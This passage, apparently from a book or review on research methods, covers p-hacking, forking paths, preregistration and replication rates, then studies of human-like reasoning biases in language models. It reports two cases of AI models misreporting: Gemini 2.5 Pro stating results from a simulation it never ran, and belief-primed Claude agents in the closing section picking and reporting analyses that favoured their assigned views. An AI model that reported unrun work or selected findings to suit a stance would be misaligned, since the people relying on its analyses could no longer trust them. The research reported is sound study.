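| Whether to add 10 people per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
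| Whether and how to adjust for sex | 11.7% |
| Whether to drop one of three conditions | 12.6% |
| The outcome and the extra people | 14.4% |
| The outcome, the extra people and the adjustment | 30.9% |
| All four | 60.7% |

Adding people after checking the results makes a false positive more likely, even though larger samples are usually better. The researcher keeps every early false positive by stopping when a result is significant, and gets another chance at one by adding people when it isn't. Checking more often raises the risk further. If researchers start with 10 people per group and test again each time they add one person to each group, up to 50 per group, they get a false positive 22 per cent of the time. In a survey that Simmons and colleagues cite, about 70 per cent of behavioural scientists admitted to deciding when to stop by looking at their results.

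The four choices do so much damage together because each can go with any of the others. There are three ways to measure the outcome, two sample sizes, three ways to treat sex and four ways to compare the conditions, which makes

3 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 72

possible analyses of one experiment. If these were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95^72, or 97.5 per cent. They use much of the same data and tend to agree, so the actual figure is 61 per cent.

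The simulation shows what can happen when researchers use all this freedom, but not how often they do. They can use it without being dishonest, because when several analyses are defensible, people easily persuade themselves that the one that gave a significant result was the right one.

Simmons and colleagues proposed disclosure as the remedy. Researchers would decide before starting when to stop collecting data, list every measure and condition, and report results with and without any exclusions and adjustments. They rejected a Bonferroni correction because nobody can say how many analyses a researcher might have tried. They also rejected Bayesian methods as a cure because these add another choice, the prior. The argument over how large precognition's effects should be, for example, was about the choice of prior.

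### Forking paths

Disclosure works only if researchers have something to disclose. In 2014, Gelman and Loken pointed out in *The Statistical Crisis in Science* that a researcher who runs a single analysis can have the same problem. They compared data analysis to a garden of forking paths, where the researcher walks down only one path but might have taken another if the data had been different.

Suppose an experiment uses erotic and romantic pictures, and people have no ability to foresee either. The researcher looks at both sets of results and tests only the one that is further from chance. This single test will be significant whenever either set would have been, and the probability of that is

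1 − 0.95^2 = 9.75 per cent.

The researcher has done only one test but has nearly doubled the rate of false positives, because the p-value is correct only if the researcher would have done the same test whatever the data showed.

Bem and his co-authors denied any such exploration and said that the hypothesis about erotic pictures came from earlier studies, in which people's bodies seemed to react a few seconds before an erotic image appeared. Gelman and Loken accepted this account of Bem's motives, but replied that the same theory could have explained many other results. If people had done worse than chance with erotic pictures, the explanation could have been that arousal interfered with their precognition. If men had done better with erotic pictures and women with romantic ones, that would have fitted what psychologists already believed about the sexes.

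Some researchers have caught the problem in their own work. Brian Nosek, Jeffrey Spies and Matt Motyl found that political extremists tended to see shades of grey as closer to black or white. Before publishing, they repeated the study with a large new sample and a fixed analysis. The new study had a 99 per cent chance of a significant result if the first estimate was right, but the result was not significant (p = 0.59).

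The argument about forking paths depends on what a researcher would have done with different data, which nobody can observe. Critics can therefore use it against almost any study without a written plan, and the researcher has no way to answer. Publishing a plan beforehand settles whether the choice of analysis depended on the data.

### Preregistration and registered reports

Medical researchers were registering trials well before psychologists adopted the practice. In their reply to Bem, Wagenmakers and colleagues suggested that researchers on precognition post their decisions online before an experiment, so that sceptics could see that nobody had searched the data for a favourable result. The table sets out the usual steps in preregistration.

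| What the researchers do | What this prevents |
| --- | --- |
| State the hypothesis and the main outcome | Presenting a pattern found in the data as a prediction |
| Fix the sample size, or a rule for when to stop | Stopping as soon as the result is significant |
| Fix the exclusions, adjustments, comparisons and statistical test | Choosing the analysis that gives the best result |
| Put the dated plan in a public registry before collecting data | Changing the plan later without leaving a trace |
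| Report all the planned analyses and label any others as exploratory | Leaving out the tests that failed |

Journals can still reject a preregistered study because its result is disappointing. Registered reports address this by having researchers submit their plan to a journal before they collect any data. Referees review the question and the method, and can ask for improvements. If they approve, the journal commits to publishing the study whatever it finds, so the researchers do not need a significant result to get published. After the researchers analyse the data, referees check that they followed the plan and that their conclusions fit the results. Kekecs and colleagues note that the *European Journal of Parapsychology* was already using an early version of this format in the 1970s.

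The ten-laboratory test of precognition was a registered report, and the researchers wrote the conclusion for each possible outcome in advance. They planned to analyse the data at five points, from 37,836 guesses to 136,080, and to stop early only if four different statistical tests all supported the same conclusion. To allow for the repeated looks, they made one of the tests stricter at each later point. Looking at the data before the end is acceptable if the plan allows for it in this way. All four tests supported the same conclusion at the first point.

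### Do registered studies find fewer effects?

If flexible analysis produces many false positives, significant results should become rarer when researchers have to register their plans. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined 55 large American trials of ways to treat or prevent heart disease. Registration became standard for such trials in 2000. Of the 30 trials published before then, 17 (57 per cent) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later (8 per cent).

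The difference is too large to be chance, but ordinary care for heart patients also improved in later years, which left less room for a new treatment to help. Kaplan and Irvin found that later trials were as likely as earlier ones to use a placebo for comparison, but patients taking a placebo may also have been taking other effective drugs. The best evidence for an effect of registration is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other outcome related to heart disease. Before registration, investigators could have presented one of those outcomes as the main result, which would have brought the success rate close to the old one.

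Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens (2021) made a similar comparison in psychology, in *An Excess of Positive Results*. They found that the results supported the article's first hypothesis in 96 per cent of 152 ordinary articles and 44 per cent of 71 registered reports.

Researchers choose which format to use, and may prefer a registered report for a doubtful hypothesis. More than half of these registered reports were replications, which researchers often run because they doubt the original finding. But even those that tested new ideas had positive results only half the time. A difference in hypotheses also cannot fully explain the 96 per cent rate in ordinary articles. If every hypothesis were true and every study had a 90 per cent chance of detecting the effect, only 90 per cent of the results would be positive. Psychology experiments often have a much lower chance than that,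 so negative results are almost certainly missing from the published literature.

Negative results may be missing because researchers turned them into positive ones by flexible analysis, or because they analysed the data properly and then did not publish. Registered reports guard against both, so comparing them with other papers cannot show how much each contributes. An experiment that assigned research teams at random to register their plans or not would give better evidence. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues say there is still only limited evidence that preregistration makes findings more credible.

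### Departures from the plan

A plan prevents flexible analysis only if researchers follow it or say where they did not. Aline Claesen and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked 27 studies published in *Psychological Science* with a preregistration badge. Only two followed their plans completely. Of the other 25, one disclosed all its departures and nine disclosed none. The changes mostly concerned sample size, exclusions and the statistical analysis. A change may be sensible, for example if a planned test does not suit the data, but readers who see the badge and never open the plan will assume that nothing changed.

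Even leading reformers have made false claims about preregistration. In 2023 a team that included Nosek and Leif Nelson, who co-wrote the Beatles paper, published *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable*. Four laboratories had used preregistration, large samples and other recommended methods to make 16 discoveries, and 86 per cent of the attempts to replicate them succeeded. The team wrote that they had preregistered all the analyses in the article, but they had preregistered only the individual experiments, not the analysis behind the main claim about replicability. When the journal retracted the article in September 2024, it also said that the authors had chosen outcomes and analyses with knowledge of the data. The authors accepted that the statement about preregistration was wrong but disputed the other criticisms.

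The critics found the problem by comparing the article with the project's public records. They could not have checked the claim without those records, so the case is partly an argument for preregistration. It also shows that referees and editors may not make the comparison themselves.

Preregistration also reveals little about what happens between the plan and the finished article. Kekecs and colleagues point out that researchers can still make mistakes with participants, mishandle data or make it up. In their project, they sent each guess straight to a public database, required experimenters to record a practice session on video, and used outside auditors. These precautions are expensive, and most studies do not need all of them.

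### Half of the papers replicated

In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) repeated studies behind 274 positive claims from 164 papers, published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals. They preregistered the replications, had other researchers review the plans, and usually had a very good chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. The replications gave a significant result in the same direction for 49.3 per cent of the papers. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

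Success rates in the six disciplines ranged from 42.5 per cent in economics to 63.1 per cent in education, with psychology at 49.0, but the differences could easily be due to chance. The definition of success mattered more, since thirteen ways of judging it gave rates from 28.6 to 74.8 per cent. The highest rate comes from combining the original data with the new data, which is a lenient test because the original result was already positive.

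Flexible analysis would produce failed replications and shrinking effects like these, but so would journals that publish mainly significant results. The original studies had a median sample of 206, and in a sample that size a correlation must reach about 0.14 to be significant. If the true correlation is 0.10, every significant result in the right direction will exaggerate it, even if the researchers chose their analysis in advance and followed it exactly. The replication results were included whether or not they were significant, so their estimates should be lower on average. Tyner and colleagues selected only positive claims, so they expected some decline.

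A failed replication also does not prove that the original claim was false, since the new study may have missed a real effect or differed from the old one in an important way. Nor does a successful replication prove a claim true, because two studies with the same faulty measure can agree. The 49.3 per cent is therefore not an estimate of how many findings are true. Tyner and colleagues also did not try to measure how much of the shortfall came from flexible analysis. That would require knowing which analyses the original researchers had tried or would have been willing to try, and few papers from those years record this.

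Other researchers can often tell which findings are doubtful. Holzmeister and colleagues had 162 social scientists trade on whether 41 online experiments would replicate. The team then repeated the 12 that the traders rated most likely to succeed, the 12 they rated least likely and two chosen at random. Ten of the top 12 replicated, compared with four of the bottom 12.

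## Neural networks and language models given the same tests

Machines that learn from data can make some of the same errors as people. A neural network is a program that learns by adjusting numerical weights until its answers fit a set of examples, and training on the wrong examples can make it underuse base rates. Researchers can change the examples and retrain a network, which they cannot do with a doctor or a juror, so networks are useful for studying what causes such errors. Researchers have also given language models several of the tests that psychologists used on people.

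### How a classifier absorbs a base rate

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into groups, often by giving each case a probability. Suppose engineers want one that estimates from a mammogram result whether a woman has cancer. Few screened women do, so the engineers train it on equal numbers of sick and healthy women. Of 1,000 women with cancer, 800 test positive, and of 1,000 without it, 96 do. After a positive result, a classifier that fits these data gives a probability of cancer of

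800 / (800 + 96) = 89 per cent.

This answer is right for the women in the training data, half of whom have cancer. At a clinic where 1 per cent of women have it, the right answer is 7.8 per cent.

The engineers can correct the answer without new data. By Bayes' rule, the classifier's odds are the prior odds in its training data times the likelihood ratio. Dividing by the training odds and multiplying by the clinic's gives

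correct odds = classifier's odds × (prior odds at the clinic / prior odds in training).

Here the odds are (800/96) × (1/99) / 1, or 0.084, a probability of 7.8 per cent. The engineers could also reweight the training data by counting each healthy woman 99 times. The 96 false positives then count as 9,504, and the probability is 800 / (800 + 9,504), again 7.8 per cent.

Both corrections assume that the test works equally well in the two populations. If the women with cancer in the training data had unusually large tumours, the 80 per cent detection rate would be too high for the clinic, and changing the base rate would not correct it.

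A network trained on groups of equal size behaves like a person who ignores the base rate. *Neural Implementation of Probabilistic Models of Cognition* (2015) uses this equivalence to model base-rate neglect in people. One part of its network stores the prior probabilities, and disrupting the connections there makes these probabilities more equal, which reduces the base rate's effect on the answer. This is one way neglect could arise, but the model is not evidence that it arises this way in the brain.

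### Learning to infer

In 2020 Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues proposed that people neglect base rates because of the problems they have learned from. *The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity* (2022) describes the theory. According to the theory, people learn a shortcut from the facts of a problem to an answer, much as a neural network does, instead of working through Bayes' rule each time. A network with limited capacity cannot handle every problem well, so training makes it accurate on the kinds that come up often and less accurate on the rest.

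An extreme example shows how this could produce neglect. Suppose a tiny network can use either the prior odds or the likelihood ratio, but not both. In its training problems, the prior odds always lie between 2 to 3 and 3 to 2, while the likelihood ratios range from 1/20 to 20. Leaving out the prior odds makes the result wrong by a factor of 1.5 at most, but leaving out the likelihood ratio can make it wrong by a factor of 20, so training will lead the network to use the likelihood ratio. Given the mammogram problem, where the prior odds are 1 to 99, it will then output 89 per cent.

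Training on strong base rates and weak evidence would have the opposite effect. The network would show conservatism, hardly moving from the prior even when the evidence was strong. The theory can therefore explain why the same person might make both errors, and why the weight people give to base rates changes so much between problems. It also predicts that people will reason badly with figures they never come across in life, such as a base rate of 50 per cent for pneumonia.

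Dasgupta and colleagues tested the theory by giving people many problems with informative evidence and uninformative base rates. People learned to ignore the base rates, and then made errors on new problems where the base rates mattered a great deal. Experience can therefore cause base-rate neglect, but it is harder to show that the people who judged the engineers and lawyers had mostly met problems with uninformative base rates in ordinary life.

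### Learning more from good news

In reinforcement learning, a person, animal or program learns how good its options are from the rewards they bring. A standard rule is

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate),

where α, the learning rate, sets how far one result moves the estimate. If a slot machine seems to pay 0.5 on average and now pays 1, a learning rate of 0.3 raises the estimate to 0.65.

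*Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning* (Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2017) found that people seem to use two learning rates. They learn more from results that confirm their choice, meaning good results from the option they chose and bad results from the one they rejected. *The computational roots of positivity and confirmation biases in reinforcement learning* (Palminteri and Lebreton, 2022) reports that the same asymmetry generally appears across settings and species.

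An invented example shows the effect. One machine pays 1 on 75 per cent of plays and the other on 25 per cent, and the player always sees both results. Suppose the player's learning rate is 0.3 for confirming results and 0.1 for the others. If a machine pays with probability p, its estimate settles on average at

p × α₁ / (p × α₁ + (1 − p) × α₂),

where α₁ is the rate for wins on that machine and α₂ the rate for losses. For the better machine, when the player is choosing it, this is 0.225/(0.225 + 0.025), or 0.9.

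| | Estimate for the better machine | Estimate for the worse machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal learning rates | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| One-sided rates, playing the better machine | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| One-sided rates, playing the worse machine | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A player who has found the better machine overestimates its advantage, so is less likely to switch after a few unlucky plays. A player still using the worse machine sees no difference between the two and has little reason to change.

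In simulations, this bias often does more good than harm. Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz found in *A Normative Account of Confirmation Bias During Reinforcement Learning* that biased learners earned more than unbiased ones. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Understanding Learning and Choice Under Uncertainty* (2025) reports that learners with a larger bias towards good results did better even when the better option changed during the task. *Moderate confirmation bias enhances decision-making in groups of reinforcement-learning agents* (2024) reports that a moderate bias also helped groups. *Some cognitive biases would contaminate even our simplest mental mechanisms*, an article from ENS, the French university where Palminteri works, suggests that building the bias into artificial intelligence could improve it.

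A useful bias is not necessarily an adaptation. If people had evolved or learned the bias because it was useful, they should adjust it to the rewards available. According to *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* (2026), studies do not always find this adjustment.

The bias may also come partly from how researchers measure it. People sometimes repeat a choice out of habit, which can look like a failure to learn from bad results. *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning* (2021) reanalysed data from 20 of Palminteri's participants. When the analysis allowed for habit, the difference between the two learning rates was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.88, compared with 0.03 before).

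*Bias or Optimality?* (2025) also argues that researchers who assume constant learning rates can confuse biased and unbiased learners. An unbiased learner who averages all past results should give each new one less weight, since the tenth result changes an average less than the second. Such a learner switches between options less and less often, as a biased learner does.

Both problems affect the interpretation of a similar experiment with a language model. *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Claude v1.3, an Anthropic model from 2023, played imaginary slot machines 96 times in each of 50 runs. The model's estimated learning rate was 0.87 after better-than-expected results and 0.10 after worse-than-expected ones. With those rates, a machine that paid out half the time would seem to pay out 90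 per cent of the time. The asymmetry reversed for machines the model had not chosen, and disappeared when someone else chose the machines.

Schubert and colleagues then trained small networks only on tasks of this kind and found the same three patterns. They suggest that the asymmetry is a rational response to the task, because such networks come close to the best possible strategy. But the best strategy has learning rates that fall over time, so *Bias or Optimality?* offers another explanation for part of the result. Under either explanation, a network can show the pattern without being trained on human text.

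### Bayes' rule with and without written steps

Many newer language models can write out intermediate steps before answering, which developers call reasoning. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal tested in October 2026 how much this helps models apply Bayes' rule. They invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments, so no model could have already read the answers. The prompt gave the prior for each class and the information needed to calculate the probability of each result. The model chose experiments one at a time and revised its probabilities after each result.

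Five models did the task without reasoning: Qwen2.5-32B and Phi-4, from 2024, and Qwen3.6-35B and two versions of Gemma 4, from 2026. None followed Bayes' rule accurately. The newer models often identified the most likely protein but gave it too much or too little probability, and the older ones did no better than guessing. By the end, every model gave the true class a probability at least 30 percentage points lower, on average, than did a program that applied Bayes' rule and chose its own experiments.

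With reasoning, the three 2026 models came very close to the correct probabilities, and the larger Gemma 4 matched the program. Most of the remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes. The models also became more consistent in a game of Twenty Questions about animals, in which Filbry and colleagues compared each model's probabilities with those implied by its earlier answers.

A harder version of the protein task had no exact formula and needed a computer simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, identified this need but had no way to run a simulation, and reported results from one it had not run. When Filbry and colleagues let it write and run code, it ran the simulation and matched the Bayesian program. Like the people in Edwards's experiments, the model did better when a computer program did the calculation.

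Models' answers also contradicted each other more across conversations than within one. Filbry and colleagues asked models for the probabilities of related future events, such as a film getting a rating of at least 90 per cent and the same film getting at least 95. The second cannot be more likely than the first. Answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the larger Gemma 4 and Qwen2.5-32B often broke such rules when each question came in a separate conversation, but much less often when all the questions came in one. With all the questions in one conversation, Gemma 4's answers broke a rule in only one of 30 cases. People asked about Linda also did better when they estimated both groups together.

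### When the probabilities have to come from data

In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (September 2026), Sun, Wang and colleagues gave models past cases instead of stated probabilities like those given for Filbry's proteins. Each case had up to five yes-or-no features and an outcome. The model estimated the probability of the outcome in a new case, and separately chose an action when told the penalty for each kind of mistake.

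Suppose a patient has a 25 per cent chance of having a disease, and missing the disease is four times as bad as treating a healthy person. Treatment is the better choice whenever the probability is above 20 per cent. A model that withholds treatment has made an error of belief if it estimated the probability at 15 per cent, and an error of decision if it estimated it at 25 per cent.

When they used reasoning, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all released between late 2025 and mid-2026, made no costly errors on problems with at most one feature. They began to make errors as Sun and colleagues added features, mainly because they got the probabilities wrong. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.5 made decision errors even on simple problems. When the prompt gave it the correct probability, it still chose the wrong action more than one time in ten.

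The errors of belief depend partly on which past cases are considered relevant. In Sun's data, the outcome depended only on how many features were present, but the prompt left this out. With five features, there were 50 cases with exactly two present, spread over ten pairs. A model that used only the cases with the same pair as the new one would have about five, too few for a reliable estimate. When Sun and colleagues scored the answers as if the particular features mattered, the errors of belief shrank. A statistician given the same list might also have used the narrower group.

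### When reasoning entrenches an opinion

Questions about real events have no stated probabilities, so it is harder to tell whether a model has revised its opinion correctly. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested models against the principle, which Dorst also discusses, that a Bayesian's opinions should not drift in a predictable direction. A model's first opinion should therefore not predict which way its reasoning will change that opinion.

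A study by He and colleagues compared the opinion at the start of a model's reasoning with the opinion at the end, across many questions. If answers that start at 80 per cent end at 83 on average, and answers that start at 20 end at 17, the reasoning has reinforced the initial opinion. They found this pattern in models from the GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama families, on forecasts, moral and political questions, and reviews of scientific papers. GPT-4o, from 2024, was among the models more prone to it.

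Where the true outcome was known, forecasts were less accurate when entrenchment was stronger, which suggests that the reasoning was not simply correcting first answers that were too cautious. Filbry's results do not contradict this, because reasoning about proteins meant calculating with given numbers. In a forecast, the model also had to decide how strong each argument was, which leaves room for its first answer to influence the rest of its reasoning.

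### The doctor, the nurse and the person who guessed

Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, gave models a problem in which Bayes' rule conflicts with a social norm. A man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and one as a nurse. The task is to judge which is the doctor, before and after learning that one of them recently performed surgery. In a 2019 study by Cao and colleagues, people answered roughly as Bayes' rule requires. But when told of someone else who thought the man was more likely to be the doctor, they judged that person unintelligent and immoral, and many used the word "sexist".

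The September 2026 study tested the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and the February 2025 version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models' answers were about as close to Bayes' rule as people's had been. Their answers also condemned others who reasoned the same way, and did so more strongly than people's answers did.

The surgery problem is a weak test of how models use base rates, though. In at least 99 per cent of trials, the models said that no nurses perform surgery. That makes the likelihood ratio infinite, so whoever performed the surgery must be the doctor, whatever the base rates for men and women. Claude gave a probability of 100 per cent every time it had to state the percentages who perform surgery first, but its median answer was 95 per cent when it stated them last. The condemnation is more interesting because it cannot come from a mistake in arithmetic.

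### The 2-4-6 task again

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, April 2026) adapted Wason's number task for language models. Each game began with three numbers that fit a hidden rule. The model guessed the rule, proposed another set of three, learned whether it fit, and guessed again, for up to 45 rounds. The model won if any of its guesses was right. Jhaveri and colleagues measured confirmation bias with Wason's ratio of sets that conflicted with the current guess to sets that agreed with it.

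Each model played 80 games. The study lists eleven models because it counts three of them twice, once with reasoning and once without. All date from 2024 or 2025.

| Model | Games won without reasoning | Ratio | Games won with reasoning | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 0.35 | 21% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 0.72 | 34% | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 0.50 | 41% | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 0.25 | – | – |
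| Llama 3.3 70B | 21% | 0.37 | – | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | – | – | 35% | 0.32 |
| QwQ-32B | – | – | 50% | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 73% | 0.66 |

Every ratio is below 1, so all the models mostly tested examples that fit their own guesses. GPT-4o succeeded only when its first guess was right, so its tests did not help it.

Models with higher ratios generally won more games. But the three Qwen3 models won more games when they used reasoning, even though their ratios fell. Jhaveri and colleagues conclude that reasoning helped in some way other than reducing bias, and suggest that it may have let the models explore longer and find harder rules.

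The choice of rules is another possible explanation. Unlike Wason's rule, many of the study's rules only partly overlapped with the obvious guesses. One game could begin with −9, 55, −71, which fits both "all odd" and "the middle number is the largest". If the second is the true rule and the model guesses the first, it can try 1, 3, 5, which fits its guess, and learn that the guess is wrong. Klayman and Ha had pointed out that positive tests like this work well in such cases, so a model that reasons carefully about the answers can make progress without trying to refute its own guesses.

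### Prompts that help and prompts that do not

Jhaveri and colleagues also tried two methods that had helped people. In one prompt, they told the model to pick a property of the last set and try its opposite, as in Branchini's experiment. In the other, they asked it for two rules, one for DAX and one for MED. Among the six models that used reasoning, the average success rate rose from 42 to 56 per cent across the two prompts. Among the other five, it rose only from 19 to 25 per cent with the opposites prompt and fell to 13 per cent with the two-rule prompt.

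Most ratios rose too, but this does not prove that less biased testing caused the improvement. QwQ-32B improved from 50 to 59 per cent with the opposites prompt, although its ratio barely changed. The prompts may also help models think of better hypotheses.

The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B on games it had played with the opposites prompt, so that it would no longer need the prompt. Training also made it better at correcting wrong answers in mathematics. Given five more attempts after a mistake, it solved 60 per cent of the problems from a 2025 competition, compared with 33 per cent for the original model. For the larger Qwen3-32B, the gain was too small to rule out chance.

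Other prompts have made some answers less accurate. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B, all from 2024. Prompts meant to reduce bias made the models much less likely to favour whichever option came first in a list, but the same approach lowered accuracy by 4.4 percentage points on questions of judgement, such as those involving base rates and anchoring.

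### A version with animals and plants

*FalsifyBench* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, June 2026) replaced the numbers in the 2-4-6 task with words, because models had probably read about the original. A game might begin with a bat, a bird and a tarsier, with "animals" as the hidden rule. The opening examples always came from a narrower group than the rule allowed, such as vertebrates, so that the first guess would usually be too narrow. As in Wason's original task, only an example that doesn't fit the guess can then refute it.

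The 12 models, mostly from 2025 and early 2026, each played 100 games of up to 20 turns. GPT-5.2-Chat won 75 per cent of its games, GPT-OSS-120B 68 per cent and GLM-5 58 per cent. Among the models without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1 did best with 41 per cent, and the others, including Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Small 24B, won between 33 and 35 per cent. The smallest models, Qwen3.5-9B and GPT-5-Nano, used reasoning but won only 21 and 12 per cent.

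Only 27 per cent of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests were positive, compared with 66 to 82 per cent for the models without reasoning. Across all 12 models, those with a higher share of positive tests tended to win less (a correlation of −0.78). The stronger models therefore avoided the typical human strategy of positive testing, which seems to conflict with Jhaveri's finding that reasoning made testing more one-sided.

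However, Jhaveri and colleagues turned reasoning on and off in the same model, while *FalsifyBench* compared models that also differ in size and training. Negative tests were also more valuable in *FalsifyBench*, so a capable model could gain more by using them.

GPT-5.2-Chat failed for a different reason. In 92 per cent of the games it lost, it guessed at least one rule about spelling, such as all the words starting with the same letter. Stronger models have come out since both studies, so these success rates probably understate what language models can do now.

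### Why do the models resemble people?

The most common explanation for human-like errors in language models is that the models learn them from human writing. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) gives this explanation for its results. In tests of 45 models from 2024 and 2025, between 17.8 and 57.3 per cent of the answers were consistent with one of eight biases.

Some of those answers were not errors. One example describes an electrician and a therapist, one in overalls and the other in a shirt and smart trousers, and asks which is the therapist. Knipper and colleagues count "the one in the shirt" as biased because each person is equally likely to be the therapist, but that is true only before the clothing is considered. Overalls are more common among electricians, so by Bayes' rule the person in the shirt is more likely to be the therapist. Knipper and colleagues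 keep the prior and discard the evidence, which is almost the opposite of base-rate neglect.

The best evidence that human text influences language models is their condemnation of people who reason about doctors and nurses. A model is unlikely to develop that attitude without learning it from people, either from their writing or from the ratings that companies use to train models further. But some resemblances to human judgement can arise without human text, as they did in Schubert's small networks.

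Limited computation explains other results better. If a model makes errors because it has too few steps to calculate, the errors should shrink when it can reason, as Filbry and colleagues found, and grow as problems become harder, as Sun and colleagues found. The explanation works less well for confirmation bias, because reasoning made the Qwen3 models' tests more one-sided and, in He's experiments, made opinions more entrenched.

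Models may also have memorised the textbook problems. This would usually hide an error, since a model trained on the solution to the mammogram problem can repeat it without being able to solve a new one. Memorisation could also produce an error if a model imitates the participants described in articles about Wason's number task. Memorised answers cannot explain the good results with invented proteins, but a memorised method could, just as a student who has learned Bayes' rule can apply it to new problems. Memorised accounts of Wason's task also cannot easily explain one-sided testing with animals and plants.

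Dasgupta's theory suggests that how a model draws conclusions should also depend on the feedback it learned from. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, compared two copies of the 2024 model Gemma 2 9B that researchers had trained to recommend flights. Over five rounds, each copy had to work out a traveller's preferences from the flights the traveller chose. One copy had learned from the traveller's real choices, and the other from the recommendations, including the mistaken ones, of a program that applied Bayes' rule.

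The copy trained on the program's recommendations agreed with Bayes' rule 84 per cent of the time, and the copy trained on the traveller's real choices 69 per cent. The original model did little better than the 33 per cent expected by chance. The real choices were the correct answers, but in the early rounds they depended on preferences that nobody could yet infer, while the program's recommendations depended only on the evidence so far. The two copies were the same size and were first trained on the same text, so neither factor can explain the difference between them.

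Training a model may improve only the skill being rewarded. When Sun and colleagues trained models to report more accurate probabilities, the models did not necessarily make better decisions.

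## AI agents analysing one data set: selective reporting by machines

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a code interpreter, to carry out a task over many steps. Given a data set and a question, an agent can choose the variables, fit statistical models and write up a result within minutes. A human analyst faces the same choices about how to analyse the data, but an agent can try far more combinations of them.

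Analysts can disagree widely without making any mistakes, and when so many answers are defensible, an analyst can pick a convenient one. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes a 2018 project in which 29 human teams used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they do, and nine did not. AI agents disagree too, even when they aren't given an opinion. *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) reports that 150 agents given the same ten years of share-trading data and the same six hypotheses differed substantially in what they chose to measure.

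### Opposite beliefs, same data

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, tested whether a stated belief is enough to make agents report results that support it. They used four questions on which researchers disagree: how immigration changes public support for welfare, whether coffee is good or bad for health, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass. For each question they wrote two opposing beliefs and gave each belief to 20 agents, making 160 agents. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, Anthropic's program for coding agents.

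On immigration, half the agents were told that they were scientists who wanted much tougher immigration laws and thought that immigration undermines support for redistribution. The other half were told roughly the reverse. All were told to analyse the data rigorously, without being asked for a particular result. Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds and could look back at its earlier results. It then chose one of its 100 models as its main finding.

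Human teams had already analysed the same survey data. Among 42 teams whose stance on immigration was known, those against it tended to report that it reduces support for welfare, and those in favour tended to report that it increases support. For each extra percentage point of immigrants in the population, the two sides' estimates of the change in support differed by 2.8 percentage points on average. Opposing agents' estimates differed by 2.0 points, which is 72 per cent of the human gap before rounding. Opposing agents also reached different conclusions on the other three questions.

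Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any true link with opinions about welfare. The agents' estimates still differed by 0.8 points, and only their choices of analysis could have caused that gap.

The 72 per cent figure comes from comparing two rather different processes. Miao and colleagues classed the human teams by whether they expected immigration to reduce support for welfare, while the agents received a whole political outlook. Each agent also reported one model out of 100, whereas the human teams reported about 21 each. That may explain why the agents' results diverged much more in statistical significance. The gap in z-scores (estimates divided by their standard errors) was 5.7 for the agents and 0.6 for the teams.

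### Which models to try and which to report

A belief can influence both which models an agent tries and which of them it reports. Researchers can seldom tell how much each effect contributes in projects with human teams, because the teams submit only their final analyses. But Miao and colleagues had logs of every model the agents tried.

In the first round, agents with opposite beliefs got almost the same results on all four questions. The gap between their results grew through the tenth round, as they saw more results and chose what to try next, and widened again when they chose a model to report. Miao and colleagues attribute the first increase to exploration and the second, measured from the tenth-round average to the reported models, to selection. Both contributed substantially on every question. This split probably understates selection, because the agents could choose from all ten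 rounds, and a random choice would usually have come from an earlier round, when the gap was smaller.

One choice the agents made while exploring was how to measure immigration. Statistical models that used the share of residents born abroad mostly found that immigration reduces support for welfare, while those that used the rate of new arrivals tended to find the opposite. Agents with pro-immigration instructions were more likely to use the rate of new arrivals and less likely to use the share born abroad.

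The logs also contain a parallel to the death-penalty study, in which students found more fault with unwelcome research. Two agents got nearly the same small negative result from a simple model. The agent with anti-immigration instructions recorded it as a consistent negative effect. The agent with pro-immigration instructions wrote that differences between countries probably distorted the result, and planned to adjust for them. Both responses are defensible. That adjustment made negative results more common on average, so the extra scrutiny did not guarantee a welcome answer. However, an agent with rounds left could keep looking for one.

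### Why reviewers passed the reports

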